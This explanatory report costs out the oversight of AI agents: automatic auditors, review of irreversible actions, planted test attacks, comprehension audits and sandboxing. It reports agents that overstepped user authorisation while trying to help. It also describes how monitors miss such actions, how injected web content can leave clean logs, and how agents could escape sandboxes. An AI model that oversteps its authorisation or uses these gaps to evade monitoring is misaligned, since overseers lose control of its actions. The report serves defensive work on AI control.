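| The researchers' own auditor | about $2,800 | 0.43 seconds | 4% |

The last row is probably too favorable, because the researchers also used their auditor to measure how well the other methods did. They also wrote the violations to look harmless in isolation, so the table doesn't show how the checks compare on ordinary traffic. Long coding sessions would probably cost more per check, since the auditor has more to read. But even at ten times the price, the automatic checks would cost less than 208 human reviewers. At an assumed $50 an hour, a ten-minute human review costs about $8.30, as much as nearly 3,000 automatic checks.

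### What runs out before the money

When Cong and colleagues tried the auditor on four weeks of records from a company's marketing agent, it flagged 2.5% of harmless actions. At that rate, the auditor would raise about 25,000 false alerts a day in the running example. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 525 people.

Checks also slow agents down if they have to finish before each action. A task with 200 actions would take about a minute and a half longer at 0.43 seconds per check, and one check in 20 takes more than 1.9 seconds. If only the high-impact actions had to wait for a check, the delay for the same task would typically be about a second.

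Better checks also require the auditor to see more confidential information. To recognise internal prices in a draft, an auditor has to read the draft and know which prices are secret. The privacy objection to stored prompts applies here too, and is stronger when a person has to read the material to resolve an alert.

### Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

Reviewers can't read everything, so they could start with the actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a customer list to a stranger. By contrast, a developer can restore the earlier version of an edited file, or recover a deleted folder while a backup exists.

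Anthropic uses a version of this rule in Claude Code's auto mode. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse those changes later. Most other actions, including web requests and changes outside the project, go to the monitor first.

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the problem in time. A back door can be undone like any other edit until the company ships the program to its customers, so someone should check reversible edits before release. Reading a file changes nothing, but an agent that has read a password can use it later.

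For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API, judging each call from its context. Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. It found signs of human involvement in 73%, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

If the running example had the same 0.8% share, about 8,100 actions a day would be irreversible, few enough to review every one. But that share is much less certain than the large sample suggests. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8% would be mistakes. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. They also couldn't always tell real work from tests.

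The figure for human involvement is an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). It also doesn't imply careful checking, since the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

The sample also can't show how actions combine, because Anthropic couldn't reliably link its customers' requests into sessions. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so a company whose agents mainly send payments could have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

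### Checking before an action or after it

A check before an action has to be quick, whereas a later one can use a slower model and consider what the agent did next. Cong and colleagues suggest checking actions before they happen if they affect the outside world, and checking less risky internal actions afterwards or by sampling.

Some attacks leave little evidence. If a web page tricks an agent into sending data to an outsider, the log may show only a successful, authorised request, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company therefore prefers to inspect outside content as its agents read it, even though this slows the agents down.

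The two kinds of check can also use different evidence. The auto mode monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the monitor towards approval, and the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. When Anthropic included both, the monitor did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

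This seems to conflict with Cong and colleagues' finding that context matters a great deal. A monitor without access to a file's contents may fail to detect that a draft includes secret prices. One solution would be to run the narrower check before an action and a fuller one afterwards, at least for reversible actions.

### A budget for one day

Suppose that 7,000 of the 10,000 high-impact actions in the running example are irreversible, and that 7 of the 20 malign actions are among them. The organisation could divide its 10,000 daily reviews like this:

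| Part of the plan | Reviews a day | Malign actions found |
|---|---|---|
| Review every irreversible action before it happens | 7,000 | 7 a day |
| Check the other 1,003,000 actions automatically and review the alerts | about 1,300 | about 11 a day |
| Review a random sample of those 1,003,000 actions | 1,500 | one every 51 days |
| Plant known malign items as a test | up to 200 | none |

The second row assumes that the automatic check flags 96% of malign actions and 2.5% of harmless ones. A second check, like the one in auto mode, then clears 95% of the false flags and keeps 89% of the true ones. The table also assumes perfect reviewers and an attacker who doesn't adapt, so the real numbers would be lower.

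Without the automatic checks, reviewers would find about 7 malign actions a day instead of 18. Using the 1,300 reviews for more random sampling would uncover only about one more every two months.

Reviewing every irreversible action takes 7,000 reviews a day, or 70% of the budget. The automatic checks alone would probably catch six of the seven malign actions, so the reviews catch about one more a day. They would be much more useful against an attacker who had learned to get past the automatic checks, because all seven could then go through without review. The organisation might decide that full review is worthwhile for deleting customer records but not for $5 payments.

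Dropping the random sample would hardly change the number of malign actions found. But the organisation could no longer put an upper limit on the number that its checks don't recognise. With the sample, that limit would be about 67 a day after a clean month. The organisation would also give up any deterrent effect of the sample, which depends on how much an attacker has to lose.

The plan also needs stored records, which use none of the review budget until somebody searches them. They let the organisation look for past attacks after it learns to recognise a new kind, as Anthropic did when it searched 481 million transcripts.

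### Testing the process with planted attacks

The random sample finds far too few malign actions to show how many the whole process misses. To measure that, staff can plant items they know to be malign and count how many get a correct verdict. If they plant 200 and the process catches 150, its sensitivity to items like these is 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That figure covers the automatic checks and the reviewers together.

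The planted items must not do any damage. When Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands, it changed only the text they saw, so the dangerous commands never ran, even if people approved them.

Planted items may also keep reviewers attentive. In the budget above, fewer than 1% of the alerts that reach reviewers are real attacks. If the automatic checks passed planted items to reviewers at the same rate as real attacks, about 170 of the 200 would reach them, and about 13% of what reviewers read would be real attacks or planted items.

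Some airports have the most experience with this method, which they call threat image projection. Their system projects fake weapons into X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener spots them. The screener gets immediate feedback and then checks the bag again without the fake item.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners' scores predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted items measure something useful, although an earlier study found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

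About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. Testing each screener k times as often changes the reliability from r to:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.9 would take about 390 images. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested.

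The results are useful only if somebody collects them. In 2016 GAO found that some American airports had not reported required data from tests of their screeners between 2009 and 2014. According to GAO, the gaps in the planted-image results limited the security agency's ability to use them to improve training.

### Do planted items resemble real ones?

Screeners have reported spotting some planted weapons because the pictures looked artificial. If reviewers learn to recognise planted attacks as fake, their scores will be a poor measure of how well they catch real ones.

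Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, with 83 professional screeners and 600 images from an airport. In about one image in six, the planted item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. They estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

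A bigger problem was that the system often put weapons in simple bags or among loose items in a tray. Excluding these easy images lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. Auditors of AI agents would make the same mistake if they planted every fake attack in a short, tidy task, when a real one might come on the third day of a long and confusing project.

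Results for auto mode also suggest caution about relying on synthetic tests. Its monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data but 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions. Part of this gap may be due to differences in the kinds of action, since the real cases involved agents that overstepped while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. An organisation could make its planted items more realistic by basing some on past incidents like these, but it still couldn't measure how well it detects attacks that nobody has imagined.

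### Testing whether people understand AI-written research

Reviewers also need someone who can explain what they are reviewing, which is becoming harder to guarantee as AI writes more of the code in AI research. In a study of open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per thousand changed lines in mid-2026 as in early 2024. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though it doesn't prove that people understand less.

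In the proposed comprehension audits, independent auditors question a team at short notice, as in an oral exam, about something like an experiment or a change to a model's training. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions. If nobody on the team adequately understands an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem.

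Auditors would choose some work because it is important or new, or because records suggest that people barely reviewed it. They would choose the rest at random, perhaps with a quota for each department. After preparing, they could drop a case chosen for its risk if they had good evidence of understanding, but they would have to complete the randomly chosen cases. They would report the two groups separately.

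The paper's sample-size analysis covers the random part:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

With a budget of 17 audits a quarter, auditors could choose nine at random and still have a 90% chance of detecting a failure rate of 25%. They could use the other eight on suspicious work. These numbers hold only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 80%, the first row would require 21 audits instead of 17.

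The audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, not sabotage. A team could understand a program well and still miss a carefully hidden back door. Nobody has yet tried the proposal in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that its grading rules need refinement.

### Would restricting agents be a better use of the money?

Limiting what agents can do may achieve more than adding reviews, because a limit such as cutting off internet access works even if no monitor recognises the attack. It also works against attackers who have nothing to lose if caught.

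The usual method is a *sandbox*, a boundary that limits which files an agent can change and which internet addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. It also explains that the agent needs both limits, because with open internet access it could send out private files, and with unrestricted file access it could escape the sandbox and get online.

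Restrictions can also make irreversible actions reversible. If the organisation in the running example kept deleted files for a week before erasing them, and this covered 3,000 of the 7,000 irreversible actions, the delay would free 3,000 reviews a day. Automatic checks on those actions would create only a few extra alerts.

The main drawback is that useful agents need some dangerous abilities. An agent that pays invoices must be able to send money, and a spending limit still allows many small thefts. Boundaries can also have gaps. Anthropic warns that approving an internet address lets an agent use every function available there, which may include uploading files to someone else's account. The well-tested standard components Anthropic uses have held up better than the parts it built itself.

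Isolation can make review harder. A customer's security software can't see inside the virtual machine that contains one of Anthropic's agents, so administrators have to rely on logs they retrieve afterwards.

Restriction makes the most sense for abilities that an agent doesn't need, since removing them barely affects its work and saves reviews every day. Reviewers can then concentrate on the remaining abilities and on attempts to use the blocked ones. Harmless agents will sometimes make such attempts too, but a blocked attempt is probably much more likely to be malign than one of the day's other million actions.
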